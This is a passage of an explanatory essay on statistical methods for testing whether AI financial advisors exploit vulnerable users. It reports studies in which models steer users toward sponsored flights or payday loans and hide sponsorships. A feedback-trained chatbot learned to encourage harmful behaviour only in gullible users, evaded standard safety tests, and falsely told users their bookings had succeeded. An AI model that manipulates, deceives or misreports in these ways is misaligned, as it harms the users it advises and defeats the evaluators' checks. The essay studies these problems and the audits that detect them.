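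*Better Understanding Triple Differences Estimators* (Ortiz-Villavicencio and Sant'Anna, 2025) shows that subtracting one difference-in-differences from another is generally invalid if the assumption about trends holds only after adjusting for differences such as age. Suppose the newspaper series appealed mainly to retired people, and more of the less numerate customers are retired. The series then raises the two groups' figures by different amounts, even if retired readers in both groups respond alike, so the subtraction doesn't remove its effect. *Matched Triple-Differences* (Liu, 2026) finds that adding the extra characteristics to the usual regression doesn't generally solve the problem, and proposes matching similar people instead. If the bank adds a region every month, Ortiz-Villavicencio and Sant'Anna warn that lumping together all the regions still waiting can introduce another bias.

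### Offering the assistant and using it

The 6 and the 10 are averages over everyone in the north, including customers who never opened the assistant. They measure the *effect of the offer*. The *effect per user* is the average change among customers who used the assistant because the bank offered it. If the assistant affects only its users, they account for the whole change, so

$\text{effect per user} = \frac{\text{effect of the offer}}{\text{share of customers who use it}}$

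Suppose 10% of less numerate customers and 50% of numerate customers used the assistant. Dividing the effect of the offer by the share who used the assistant gives an effect per user of 6 / 0.10 = 60 points for less numerate customers and 10 / 0.50 = 20 points for numerate customers. The gap between the groups (less numerate minus numerate) is −4 points for the effect of the offer and +40 points for the effect per user.

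A regulator who wants to know how the launch changed the savings of less numerate people in the north needs the effect of the offer. An accusation of exploitation concerns what the assistant does to the people it advises, so the effect per user is more relevant, but it is also harder to estimate. If each effect of the offer has a margin of error of 3 points, the margin is 30 points for the per-user effect of 60 and 6 points for the per-user effect of 20. The 40-point gap between them then has a margin of about 31 points.

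The newspaper series would also cause a larger error in the gap between effects per user. If the true effects were 3 and 7 points, the effects per user would be 30 and 14, and the gap would be 16 points instead of 40. *Triple Instrumented Difference-in-Differences* (2025) gives formal conditions for estimating effects per user in this kind of design, including assumptions about trends in both use and outcomes. Dividing the −4-point gap by the −40-point difference in use gives 10 points, which isn't the effect per user in either group.

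The assistant may also affect people who never use it. A numerate man who learns about Fund X from the assistant might recommend it to his less numerate mother. Her purchase would count towards her group's 6 points, so dividing those points by the 10% who used the assistant would exaggerate its effect on them. *Three's a crowd* (2026) examines spillovers like this, which can also distort the triple difference. The 10% who tried the assistant may also have been unusually confused or unusually keen, so the 60-point estimate is weak evidence of how it would affect the other 90%.

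Groups can differ enough in their use of AI advisors to distort comparisons of the advisors' effects. Walster and Waters, in *The Early Adopters*, report American survey data from 2025 in which 14% of people aged 18 to 25 had used an AI chatbot for financial advice, compared with 11% of those aged 26 to 35 and 1% of those aged 65 and over. If an advisor moved its users in the youngest group by 20 points and its users in the oldest group by 60, the average effect of offering it would be 2.8 points for the youngest group and 0.6 for the oldest at those rates of use. A study that reported only the effect of the offer would suggest that young people were more susceptible.

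The choice matters less for some other markers. Walster and Waters found that use was about the same among financially healthy and financially vulnerable households, so comparing them should give similar results either way.

The bank should still count its own users. Overall use was 7% in this survey, up from 3% a year earlier, compared with 40% in the JD Power survey. The surveys differ in timing and wording, and an assistant inside a banking app may reach people who would never look for a chatbot. Only 3% of people aged 65 and over trusted chatbots for financial advice, so those who used one may not be typical of their age group.

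### Points, proportions and logits

If almost everyone in a group already chooses Fund X, an advisor can't raise that share by many percentage points. Statisticians therefore often measure influence as a change in *logits*, the logarithms of the odds. An increase of one logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. If half of a group would choose the fund anyway, the odds go from 1 to 1 to about 2.7 to 1, and the share rises 23 points, to 73%. If 90% would choose it anyway, the same increase takes the odds from 9 to 1 to about 24 to 1, and the share rises only 6 points, to 96%.

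This could explain the bank's original figures. Suppose the assistant raised the share choosing Fund X from 50% to 70% among less numerate customers and from 90% to 96% among the rest. Those are increases of 20 and 6 points, but the pushes are 0.85 and 0.98 logits, so the push was slightly larger for the more numerate customers.

The northern figures depend just as much on the choice of measure. Without the assistant, 22% of the less numerate customers and 52% of the numerate customers would have chosen Fund X. The assistant raised these shares by 6 and 10 points, which are increases of 27% and 19% respectively. The less numerate customers therefore responded less in percentage points but more relative to their starting share. Their response was also smaller in logits, at 0.32 against 0.41.

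The data alone can't determine which scale is right. Percentage points are the right scale for finding how many people the assistant moved into an overpriced fund, because each point stands for the same number of customers in a group of a given size. Logits may be better for measuring how easily the assistant sways a person, but only if they describe how people really choose. A gap between groups is more convincing if it has the same sign on every reasonable scale.

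### Too few customers and too many subgroups

Measuring the gap between two groups' effects takes far more people than measuring the average effect. The statistician Andrew Gelman explains why in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). Suppose a bank gives the assistant to a random half of $N$ customers, and half the customers with the assistant and half of those without it are less numerate. Estimating the average effect means comparing two halves of the sample. Estimating the gap means comparing four quarters, whose averages vary more by chance because each quarter has fewer people. The typical chance error is $2\sigma/\sqrt{N}$ for the average effect and $4\sigma/\sqrt{N}$ for the gap, where $\sigma$ measures how much individual choices vary.

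If the gap is also half as large as the average effect, its ratio to its chance error is only a quarter of the average effect's. Chance error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the bank needs $4^2 = 16$ times as many customers to detect the gap as reliably as the average effect. The northern effects of 6 and 10 points fit this case, since they average 8 and differ by 4. In a randomised experiment, the bank would need roughly 1,100 customers for an 80% chance of detecting the average effect and about 17,000 for the same chance of detecting the gap.

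A larger gap can be detected with fewer customers. To detect the gap between the original 20 and 6 points, the bank would need only about three and a half times as many customers as it would to detect the average effect. These figures are for groups of equal size. If only one customer in ten had low numeracy, the bank would need nearly three times as many customers as it would with equal groups to detect the same gap.

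Small studies also exaggerate the gaps they find. In Gelman's calculation, a study with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect has only a 10% chance of detecting a gap half that size. When it does detect the gap, its estimate is on average more than three times too large, because a smaller estimate wouldn't have been statistically significant. If the true northern gap were 4 points, a bank that detected it would typically report a gap of about 14.

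A researcher who finds no group difference with one marker of vulnerability can try another. If she tests twenty markers that are unrelated to each other and make no difference, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will look significant at the usual 5% level. She can test age alone several times by defining "old" as over 60, 65 or 70. In a joke on the statistics blog Data Colada, a researcher misses significance, splits the sample by the age of participants' fathers, and gets the result he wanted.

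Data Colada also describes the subtler mistake of calling two groups different because the effect is significant in one and not in the other. Suppose the assistant moves less numerate customers by 10 points and numerate customers by 6, each with a margin of error of 8. Only the first effect is significant, but the 4-point difference between them has a margin of error of about 11, so the groups may well have responded equally.

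Researchers usually guard against selective reporting by writing down the marker, the cut-off and the outcome before looking at the results, and then reporting every comparison. A regulator should ask the same of a bank that claims to have found no gap, since the bank could have searched for a marker that made its assistant look harmless.

### Testing customers too late

The bank also has to measure vulnerability before the launch, because the assistant may change it. Suppose that without the assistant, 20 of the 100 less numerate customers in the north and 50 of the 100 numerate ones would choose Fund X. The assistant teaches 30 of the less numerate customers how fees and compounding work. All 30 then choose Fund X, and the assistant doesn't affect anyone else.

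If the bank tested numeracy before the launch, it finds that the share of less numerate customers who choose the fund rose from 20% to 44%. These are the 30 learners and 14 of the other 70. The effect is 24 points for less numerate customers and zero for numerate customers, so the gap is +24 points.

If it tests numeracy a year later, the 30 learners are classed as numerate. The remaining 70 less numerate customers still choose Fund X 20% of the time, so the effect on the less numerate appears to be zero. Of the 130 customers classed as numerate, 80 choose the fund, or about 62%, compared with 50% of numerate customers in the south. The gap therefore appears to be about −12 points, even though the assistant influenced only customers who were less numerate at the start.

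Caron warns more generally that if a policy causes the people most sensitive to it to join a particular group, that group will look more sensitive than it was. Inexperience is especially prone to this problem because, unlike date of birth, it changes as people use the assistant. A bank that guessed customers' numeracy from the questions they asked the assistant would have a worse problem, because it couldn't do the same for customers in the south, who had no assistant.

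### Is low numeracy responsible for the gap?

Even a well-measured gap between two groups may have little to do with the marker that defines them. The less numerate customers in the north may also be older, be poorer and open the banking app less often. Caron divides the gap into a part caused by group membership and a part that comes from members' other characteristics.

If the less numerate customers had better numeracy but were otherwise the same, the assistant might have moved them by only 3 points, because they rarely open the app. In that case, low numeracy accounts for 3 of the 6 points by which the assistant actually moved them. Their other characteristics account for the difference between 3 points and the 10-point effect on the other customers, which is −7. The two parts add up to the gap of −4, so these customers responded less as a group even though low numeracy made them more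 responsive.

To estimate the missing 3, the researcher has to find numerate customers who resemble the less numerate ones in other ways, and assume that she has measured everything else that affects their response. Adjusting for other characteristics can change a study's conclusion. Caron reanalysed data from Gruber's 1994 study of laws that required health insurance to cover childbirth. A simple comparison of groups suggested that employers had passed the cost on to the workers most likely to use the cover. The evidence for this was weaker when Caron held other characteristics constant.

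### From a gap to a mechanism

A researcher who has shown that numeracy is responsible for a reliable gap between groups still wants to know how the assistant influenced people. Fu and Slough (2026), in *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects and Causal Mechanisms*, examined the 2021 volumes of three leading political science journals. They found that 56% of quantitative studies compared effects between groups, and 95% of those used the comparison to draw conclusions about mechanisms. They then worked out when such conclusions are justified.

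The savings assistant could move a customer by several routes. It might take advantage of her inability to work out the fee, but it might also tell her something useful or simply settle her doubts. If the routes add up, the gap between low-numeracy ($L$) and high-numeracy ($H$) customers is

$\text{gap} = (F_L - F_H) + (R_L - R_H)$

where $F$ is the average change through the fee route and $R$ is the change through all the others. The gap is evidence about the fee route only if $R_L$ equals $R_H$, so that numeracy makes no difference to any other route. Fu and Slough call this an exclusion assumption. If it holds and the gap isn't zero, the fee route must have moved at least one customer. The gap doesn't show how many.

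Numeracy almost certainly fails this condition, because it also affects people's confidence in their own judgement and how far their initial choice is from a good one. The routes may also interact. A customer who gets a good explanation of emergency savings may trust the assistant more and check the fee less carefully, in which case the effects of the two routes don't simply add up.

A narrower marker of vulnerability would help isolate the cause of the gap between groups. The researcher could compare customers who have the same general numeracy but differ in whether they can weigh a yearly fee against a one-off charge. But those who can't may also be less confident about funds in general. She would have to argue separately that this doesn't explain the gap, because she couldn't tell from the gap alone.

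Even when the exclusion assumption holds for people's preferences, it can fail for their choices. Fu and Slough illustrate this with voters who learn that a politician is corrupt. In their model, the news lowers each voter's opinion of the politician by an amount that depends only on how much that voter dislikes corruption, and not on party loyalty. Yet independents change their votes more than loyal partisans do, because most partisans favor one side too strongly for the news to change their vote. A researcher who saw only the votes might wrongly conclude that partisans had dismissed the news.

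A larger sample doesn't solve this problem. In Fu and Slough's simulations, when the politician was either very popular or very unpopular, researchers were more likely to detect the misleading difference associated with party than the real one associated with dislike of corruption. An earlier version of the paper, Fu and Slough (2025), includes an example in which the effect is −15 percentage points for one group and zero for another, even though the trait that distinguishes them alters no mechanism.

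The bank also observes a yes-or-no choice. Suppose customers choose Fund X once they rate it above 75 out of 100, and the assistant adds 10 points to every customer's rating. If 20% of less numerate customers and 6% of numerate customers start between 65 and 75, the share choosing the fund rises by 20 percentage points in the first group and 6 in the second. These are the original figures, even though the assistant had the same influence on everybody.

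The researcher could instead ask customers to rate the fund, or ask how much they would pay to have it rather than another. A rating scale with only a few steps would have the same problem, though less severely. The pension experiment came closer to what she needs, because it measured how far people moved their portfolios towards the recommended one. If she only has data on choices, she can use a statistical model to infer the preferences behind them, but her conclusion then depends on the model's assumptions about how those preferences vary.

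Fu and Slough also suggest looking at the size of the gap when numeracy affects several routes. This requires estimating how large a gap each route would produce, just as the earlier calculation required knowing how often a harmless assistant would produce one. Such estimates are hard to obtain because most theories in the social sciences predict only the direction of a difference.

### When there is no gap

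By Fu and Slough's reasoning, a bank accused of exploiting less numerate customers would prove little by showing that its assistant affected all customers equally. Even if the exclusion assumption held and the bank had measured preferences directly, the assistant might exploit nobody, everybody equally, or only people with a weakness unrelated to numeracy.

Testing several markers can help. If the researcher finds no gap between users with high and low general numeracy, but finds one between users who are better and worse at comparing fees, then the fee route may well be active and general numeracy was the wrong marker for it. However, she needs the exclusion assumption to hold for each marker she relies on.

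The bank may also have missed a real gap. With 1,100 customers, it would fail to detect the northern gap about nine times out of ten. A study of any size can miss a gap in the effects per user if the groups use the assistant at different rates. If 30% of numerate customers in the north had used the assistant instead of 50%, and the effects per user had stayed the same, the offer would have had a 6-point effect in both groups. The bank could then truthfully report no gap in the effect of the offer, even though the assistant moved less numerate users three times as far, on average, as numerate users.

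## Does the advisor give vulnerable users different advice?

A bank can measure its effect gap perfectly and still not know whether the assistant gives everyone the same advice. Suppose the assistant recommends Fund X to 50% of less numerate customers and 20% of the others. If the recommendation makes 40% of those who hear it in the first group switch, and 30% in the second, the choice shifts are 20 and 6 points, which match the original figures. An assistant that recommends Fund X to everybody would produce the same shifts if the recommendation made 20% of the first group and 6% of the second switch.

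Let $r$ be the share of a group that receives the recommendation and $f$ the share of those people who switch because of it. With $L$ for low numeracy and $H$ for high, the gap is

$r_L f_L - r_H f_H = (r_L - r_H) f_L + r_H (f_L - f_H)$

The first term comes from the assistant treating the groups differently, and the second from the groups responding differently. They are 12 and 2 points for the selective assistant, and 0 and 14 points for the one that recommends Fund X to everybody. The exact split depends a little on which group's rates are used as weights. The researcher can't tell the two assistants apart from customers' choices, but she can by asking the assistant for advice herself.

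### The same question from two people

In a *paired audit*, she sends the advisor the same request twice, changes one detail about the user, and compares the recommendations. She might ask how to invest £10,000 for thirty years, saying in one version that she is hopeless with percentages and in the other that she is good with them. To test other markers, she could change the user's date of birth, level of schooling or number of funds bought before. Chatbots' answers vary between runs, so she repeats each version many times.

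No customer hears the advice, so nobody's trust or confidence can affect the result, and $f$ drops out. Anagol and colleagues had to hire people to pose as insurance customers, and their manner might have differed between visits, whereas researchers can send a chatbot exactly the same words each time.

Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) ran such an audit on 13 models in *Et Tu, Brute?*. They invented 32 users, all called Alex, who differed in finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Each Alex made the same kind of request, such as help with travel to a meeting in Chicago, and the model recommended five options from a fixed list of 200. The models could look up Alex's details in a profile or, in some versions of the audit, infer them from his emails.

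Eight of the models consistently recommended more expensive options to wealthy users. With the profile available, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 recommended flights to wealthy users that cost $198 more on average, and health insurance that cost $284 a month more. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the differences were $92 for flights and $122 a month for insurance. Most of the gap came from higher prices for wealthy users, whose recommended flights cost $85 more than those recommended without any personal details. Flights recommended to poor users cost $51 less.

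The details that affect the advice may not be the ones an auditor thinks of. Hiding Alex's finances nearly eliminated the differences in flight prices, but hiding his job raised GPT-5.5's insurance difference from $122 to $171, perhaps because the model then relied more on the financial details. How a model learns a detail also matters. With Opus 4.8, the difference in flight prices was $248 when the model could open only two emails and $59 when it could read the whole inbox. A blunt statement that the user is hopeless with percentages might likewise produce a larger difference than the same information scattered through months of conversation.

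### Is the difference good for anyone?

Priyanshu and colleagues say that the price difference doesn't by itself show whether users are better or worse off. Wealthy travellers may want the better seat, and poor ones may be glad that the assistant didn't suggest it. The models also tended to recommend insurance with lower deductibles (the amount a patient pays before the insurer does) and broader cover to richer people. A cheap plan with a high deductible could be a bad choice for somebody with a chronic illness and no savings. Differences by age are similarly ambiguous, because good advice also depends on age.

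A user's stated goal can partly replace the missing benchmark. When users asked for the cheapest flight, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash still recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones. It is hard to call that tailoring, because the users had said what they wanted. With the same instruction, Opus 4.8's difference was only $20, so much of its usual difference may have come from assumptions about what wealthy people like.

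No seller gained from these recommendations. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a case where sellers could gain. They suggested to chatbots on a flight-booking site, without ordering them, that they favour certain sponsoring airlines. The chatbot then had to recommend either a sponsored flight or an otherwise similar unsponsored one that cost about half as much. Details in the user's message, such as an occupation, implied high or low social status.

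Of 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. On average they recommended it to 64.1% of high-status users and 48.6% of low-status ones. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on ten other models that anyone can download. All ten recommended the sponsored flight more often to high-status users, though only three of the differences were statistically significant on their own.

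This would mislead an investigator who treats a larger effect on vulnerable people as the sign of exploitation. Suppose low status is the marker of vulnerability, nobody would choose the expensive flight without advice, and everybody follows the chatbot. The effect is then 15.5 points smaller for low-status users than for high-status users, even though the advice benefits a sponsor and makes both groups overpay. If instead 90% of low-status users and 60% of high-status users follow the advice, the effect is about 44 points for low-status users and 38 points for high-status users. The effect is now larger for low-status users, although the chatbot still gives the worse advice more often to high-status users.

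The chatbots may be taking into account how much the extra cost would hurt the user. Wu and colleagues measure the cost to a user as the ticket price divided by her wealth, so an extra $600 counts for much less if she is rich. Most models' recommendations were sensitive to this measure. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, recommended the sponsored flight 15% of the time when Maier and colleagues told it the user had $500, and 93% of the time when they told it she had $200,000. Changing the airline's commission made little difference. This spares the people who can least afford the ticket, but rich travellers still get nothing for the extra money.

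Chatbots may also be less likely to tell poorer users that a flight is sponsored. In a second experiment, the user asked for a specific unsponsored flight, and Wu and colleagues checked whether the chatbot mentioned a sponsored alternative anyway and disclosed the sponsorship. In their published figures for 19 models that reasoned before answering, 14 hid the sponsorship more often from low-status users and four hid it more often from high-status users. The average difference was about 6 points, and most of the differences for individual models could be due to chance. Among models that answered without that reasoning, ten hid the sponsorship more often from low-status users and six hid it more often from high-status users.

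When they reasoned first, two of the models, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 Next, also brought up the sponsored flight more often with low-status users (53% against 31% for Llama, 55% against 31% for Qwen). So the same kind of commercial instruction can lead models to treat richer users worse on one measure and poorer users worse on another. An auditor who records only the final recommendation would miss the worse treatment of poorer users.

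She also has to decide how to score the replies. Maier and colleagues had three AI models classify the same 1,000 answers, and the models counted the sponsored flight as the recommendation in 47%, 65% and 71% of them. Scoring errors matter less when they affect both versions of a request equally. However, a scoring model that classifies polite, hesitant advice to novices as a recommendation could create a false difference between the versions.

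### Worse answers

A chatbot can also fail some users without steering them toward a particular choice. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) found that all the models it tested did somewhat worse when the user appeared to have less education, weaker English or both. The problem was especially clear for foreign users with little formal schooling, but being foreign mattered much less for well-educated users. Anthropic's Claude also withheld information from less educated users more often. Developers have replaced their 2024 models several times since, so these results are better evidence that the problem can occur than of how common it is now.

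Suppose the bank's assistant explains the fee correctly to graduates but gets it wrong for people who left school at 16. A paired audit would detect the difference, and a benchmark would show that the second group had received worse advice. Yet if the mistake neither benefited the bank nor improved the assistant's score on its training objective, it would be an honest error. Withholding an answer is harder to classify, because it may not move the customer towards any option.

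*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* suggests that training on human preferences may inadvertently reward less accurate answers to less educated people. If so, training encourages the harm, and calling the poorer answers honest errors would be too generous. The audit can't determine whether this happened, because a model that is bad at helping these users could give the same wrong answer as one that training has rewarded for misleading them.

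### How training can single people out

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, deliberately produced the more worrying kind of model. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta chatbot that already had safety training. Over several rounds, they trained it further to make responses that earned a thumbs-up from simulated users more likely and responses that earned a thumbs-down less likely.

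In one setting, users told the chatbot about a temptation such as drug use or theft. Another AI model supplied the users' ratings. Some users, whom the researchers call "gameable", approved when the chatbot encouraged the behaviour, and the rest rated it more sensibly. Gameable users also had backgrounds that made them seem gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, while the others seemed independent.

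Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. It didn't need users to be labelled as gullible, since the researchers got similar results when users' backgrounds differed in other ways.

One might expect the 98% to outvote the 2%. An example with invented approval rates shows why they don't:

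| How the chatbot behaves | Approval from the 98% | Approval from the 2% | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 80% | 20% | 78.8% |
| Harmful with everyone | 10% | 90% | 11.6% |
| Harmful only with the 2% | 80% | 90% | 80.2% |

A chatbot that couldn't tell the groups apart would get the best ratings by being honest, because harming everyone would lower its ratings drastically. Once it can tell them apart, it can gain approval from the 2% without losing any from the others. Average approval rises only slightly because these users are rare, but no loss in ratings offsets the gain. The same would be true of a savings assistant trained on acceptances if customers' questions revealed which of them would accept a bad fund.

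Ordinary testing could easily miss this. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored about the same as the original on standard tests of toxicity and of *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Adding safety examples to the training data didn't help much, even when they made up three quarters of it. Williams and colleagues did show the difference by giving the model two nearly identical users with different character traits, which is in effect a paired audit, but they knew which traits to change. An outside auditor who varied only age and education might find no difference in a model that had learned to treat lonely users differently.

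The users were simulated, and the researchers had decided in advance that some would reward harmful advice. The experiment shows how such feedback affects a model during training, but it doesn't measure how many real people would give it. The models were also small by today's standards. However, several versions of Google's Gemma 2 also learned harmful behaviour when all users were gameable, and the largest of these was over three times the size of the Llama model.

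A study by Wen and colleagues from the same period supports part of the result with real people. As Williams and colleagues describe it, training on human ratings led models to mislead the people who checked their answers to factual and programming questions. Those people were outside evaluators rather than users. A model usually has no information about an outside evaluator, so it can learn tricks that work on evaluators in general but can't identify the gullible ones. If a bank trains its assistant on ratings from its own customers, the assistant has much more information about the people rating it.

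Training can cause harm without teaching the chatbot to target particular users. In another of the experiments, users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, and the booking system returned an error that they couldn't see. They disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. It had no reason to treat some users differently, because none of them could see the error.

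### Who wrote the question?

A paired audit holds the request fixed, but real novices and experts ask different questions. Choukhmane and colleagues could measure how much this matters because their simulated savers used requests written by real people. To compare two groups, they simulated 1,000 working lives twice, once with each group's requests, and kept pay rises, job losses and market returns the same. Any difference in the results could only come from the wording of the requests and the model's response to it.

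Requests from people with low financial literacy led to about 4% less wealth at age 60, or roughly $46,000. The advice put 2.35 percentage points less of these simulated people's money into risky assets, mostly shares, which grow faster on average, though it didn't lead them to save less. Requests from people who had never used AI for financial advice led to almost 6% less wealth because the model advised them to save less.

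The lower figure for less literate people doesn't necessarily mean they are worse off. Many respondents mentioned how they felt about risk, and somebody who asks for a safe investment should hear more about bonds. But a person who doesn't know that shares tend to grow faster may ask for safety without realising that she will probably earn less. We can't tell from the wording alone which is happening.

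For gender, Choukhmane and colleagues separated the effect of the request from the effect of knowing who sent it. They took the 83% of requests that didn't mention the writer's gender and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. Some requests by women therefore carried a man's label, and the reverse. They then estimated

$\text{risky share} = \beta_D \times \text{woman wrote it} + \beta_S \times \text{labelled a woman} + \text{other terms}$

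where each description counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if it isn't, and the other terms cover age, income and employment. The $D$ stands for demand, meaning what people ask, and the $S$ for supply, meaning how the model responds to the label. The estimate of $\beta_D$ was −0.92 percentage points and that of $\beta_S$ was −0.54. So Choukhmane and colleagues attribute about two thirds of the difference to the requests and one third to the label.

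An ordinary paired audit would have found a difference of only 0.54 points. The full difference was 1.46 points, but across all requests, including those that mentioned gender, it was 3.48 points, so the researchers think their experiment probably understates the effect of gender. They also leave open whether the model's response to the label reflects a reasonable guess about women's tolerance of risk or a stereotype from its training data.

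They didn't run a label test for financial literacy because they saw no obvious reason for the model to respond to it. But less educated users received poorer answers in 2024, which is a reason to try one. The bank could take its customers' real questions, randomly add a statement of high or low numeracy, and estimate both effects in the same way. The result might still depend on the label, since customers reveal poor numeracy more often through mistakes and odd questions than by stating it.

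If most of a difference in advice comes from the questions users ask, it is harder to accuse the assistant of treating anyone unfairly, though a good adviser does more than answer a confused customer's question as asked. Choukhmane and colleagues replaced people's own requests with a detailed one that described their finances and asked for professional-standard advice. The model then recommended smaller spending cuts after a job loss, so it could give better advice, but users had to know how to ask for it.

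### The same advice for everyone

Knowing how to ask helps even more when the chatbot has a sponsor. Maier and colleagues added one sentence to the request for a flight, asking for a neutral comparison table and then the cheapest acceptable option. Across the ten downloadable models, the rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0%. The table may not account for the whole drop, since asking for the cheapest acceptable flight without a table lowered the rate to 2.4%.

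Suppose half of experienced users add that sentence and only one novice in twenty does. The sponsored flight then goes to about 24% of experienced users and 45% of novices. A paired audit that sent the same request with "I'm new to this" or "I do this all the time" attached could still find no difference, because the chatbot would treat the same request the same way for both groups. The sponsor would still earn most of its money from people who didn't know what to ask.

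The bank's assistant could do the same by playing down Fund X's fee to every customer, since those who are good with numbers would work out the cost and choose something else. The audit would show that the assistant doesn't single out the other customers, but the bank would still profit because they can't work out the cost. An honest assistant might need to give them different advice that states the cost in pounds.

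Some requests come mostly from vulnerable users. Maier and colleagues also told chatbots to promote payday lenders, which make small, expensive short-term loans, and then had a user describe serious money problems. Two OpenAI models promoted such a loan in all 200 conversations, and the ten other models did so in 958 of 1,000, by a keyword count that the researchers think is slightly too high. Adding a cue about age or schooling could hardly raise rates like these, so a paired audit would find almost no difference, even though nearly everyone who sends such a message is already in financial trouble.

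## Which further tests can tell exploitation from help?

Suppose a paired audit finds that the bank's assistant recommends Fund X to everybody in the same words. The less numerate customers still moved 20 points and the others 6, and the investigator can't yet tell whether the advice exploits or helps them. By the three-part definition of exploitation, she needs to find out whose interest the advice serves and whether the customers who followed it lost anything. She can test whose interest it serves by changing what the bank earns. To find out whether customers lost anything, she can look at dominated options, compare customers with experts, let customers reconsider, or follow what they do later.

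### Change what the provider earns

This test is cleanest if the developer varies the bank's earnings from Fund X but changes nothing that matters to customers, including the fund itself and its fee. The developer could build two versions of the assistant, one for a bank that earns an extra percentage point a year on Fund X and one for a bank that earns the same on every fund, and assign customers at random. The effect gap should be larger in the first version if the assistant exploits less numerate customers, and the same in both if it is honest, since an honest assistant has no reason to respond to a margin that customers never see.

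Suppose 42% of less numerate customers choose Fund X with the first version and 30% with the second, compared with 58% and 55% of numerate customers. The margin raised the share choosing Fund X by 12 points among the less numerate and 3 points among the others, so it widened the gap between the assistant's effects on the two groups by 9 points. The investigator doesn't need a comparison group without an assistant, because she would subtract that group's results from those for both versions, and the subtractions would cancel out. She can therefore run this test even after the bank has given every customer the assistant.

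If she can't run an experiment, she can wait for a fund company to change the commission it pays. The studies of Italian mortgages and Indian insurance agents used similar changes in human advisers' incentives.

The test has to compare one advisor with another, not with no advisor. Zac and Gal gave 265 people 15 euros each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep whatever they didn't spend. Some used ordinary search, some used ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, and some used a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them towards more expensive products. People with a chatbot spent more than people with search, and the increase was largest with the instructed version, at over one euro on average. The ordinary chatbots raised spending too, apparently because they favoured established brands over best sellers. A researcher who compared the instructed chatbot with search would therefore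 blame the instructions for some spending that an ordinary chatbot would also have caused.

The incentive test can falsely indicate exploitation or miss it. If the fund company cuts customers' fees when it raises the commission, an honest assistant should recommend the fund more often, and the people who follow advice most readily will change their choices most. An assistant trained on acceptances may not respond to the bank's margin, because training doesn't reward the margin. To test that assistant, the developer would have to train a second version without the reward for acceptances. A higher margin might also make the assistant mislead everyone equally, which would leave the gap unchanged, so the investigator should look at each group's choice shift as well as the gap.

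Even if the advice clearly responds to incentives, customers may not have lost, because slanted advice can be better than none, as it may have been for Italian borrowers. Suppose the assistant used to recommend Fund X to half of each group and now recommends it to everyone because it pays the provider more. The gap between the groups could double while customers who had kept their savings in cash end up better off.

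### Look for options nobody should want

To find out whether customers lost, the investigator can look for dominated options, such as Fund X when a cheaper fund has identical holdings. She can then count how many customers in each group the assistant moves into the worse fund and how many it moves out. An assistant that helps less numerate customers should move them out of the worse fund, and one that exploits them should move them in. The experiment with two providers and different fees used this method. If the bank sells no such pair, she could persuade it to offer one temporarily, but she would have to compensate anyone who ended up in the worse fund.

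Honest error can also move people into a dominated option, for example when the assistant relies on an old list of fees. The investigator can separate error from exploitation by combining this test with the last one. Suppose she finds 20 pairs of funds, and in half of them the worse fund earns the bank more. An assistant with an old fee list should make mistakes in both halves. If it recommends the worse fund in eight of the ten pairs where that fund earns the bank more, and in none of the other ten, an old list is a poor explanation.

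She should also check that the supposedly worse fund really is worse. *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues, 2015) mentions research by Hortaçsu and Syverson on index funds, where investors often pay for expensive "brand name" funds. They seem to do so partly for features other than returns, such as tax exposure and the number of other funds the same company offers. A saver who wants all her funds in one place may have a good reason to pay slightly more.

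More seriously, good behaviour on this test may not extend to other choices. A bank knows that anyone can compare the fees of two otherwise identical funds, so it has good reason to make the assistant get those right. The assistant could still steer the same customers badly when they choose between paying into a pension and paying off the mortgage, where the right answer is hard to check. Moving vulnerable customers into dominated options is therefore stronger evidence of harm than moving them out is evidence of honesty.

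### See what experts buy for themselves

Where no option is dominated, an investigator can look at what well-informed people choose for themselves. Bronnenberg and colleagues did this to find out whether shoppers who pay extra for famous brands are making a mistake. In 2013, the pharmacy chain CVS sold 100 tablets of Bayer aspirin online for $6.29 and 100 tablets of its own aspirin, with the same dose and active ingredient, for $1.99. Some shoppers might still have good reasons to prefer Bayer, so the researchers looked at what pharmacists buy.

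"Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?" matched American households' purchases from 2004 to 2011 with a survey of the shoppers' knowledge and occupations. Pharmacists chose the national brand for only 9% of their headache remedies, compared with 26% for the average consumer. The pattern depended more on specific knowledge than on general education. Registered nurses could name the active ingredients far better than lawyers, although on average they had less schooling and earned less. Among shoppers who knew all the ingredients and believed store brands were just as safe, education and occupation made little further difference to which brand they bought.

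The inference from these figures depends on the brand being worth the same to informed and uninformed shoppers, which Bronnenberg and colleagues call their key assumption. If so, uninformed shoppers would be better off choosing as pharmacists do. To support this assumption, they compared people who shopped in the same chain, area and quarter, allowed for income and other characteristics, and matched products on every physical attribute in the data. They also checked people who no longer worked in their field, because a working pharmacist might get free samples or a staff discount.

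Experts sometimes choose the expensive option too. Chefs bought more store-brand salt, sugar and baking soda than other people did, but across 241 kinds of food and drink, being a chef reduced the chance of buying a national brand by only about 2% on average. Even experts will pay for the brand for most of these products. The method is useful because it can also suggest that an apparently foolish choice isn't foolish.

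For the savings assistant, the experts might be actuaries or pension economists, and the investigator should record their own holdings before the assistant can advise them. Less numerate customers' choices should move closer to the experts' if the assistant is helping them and further away if it is exploiting them.

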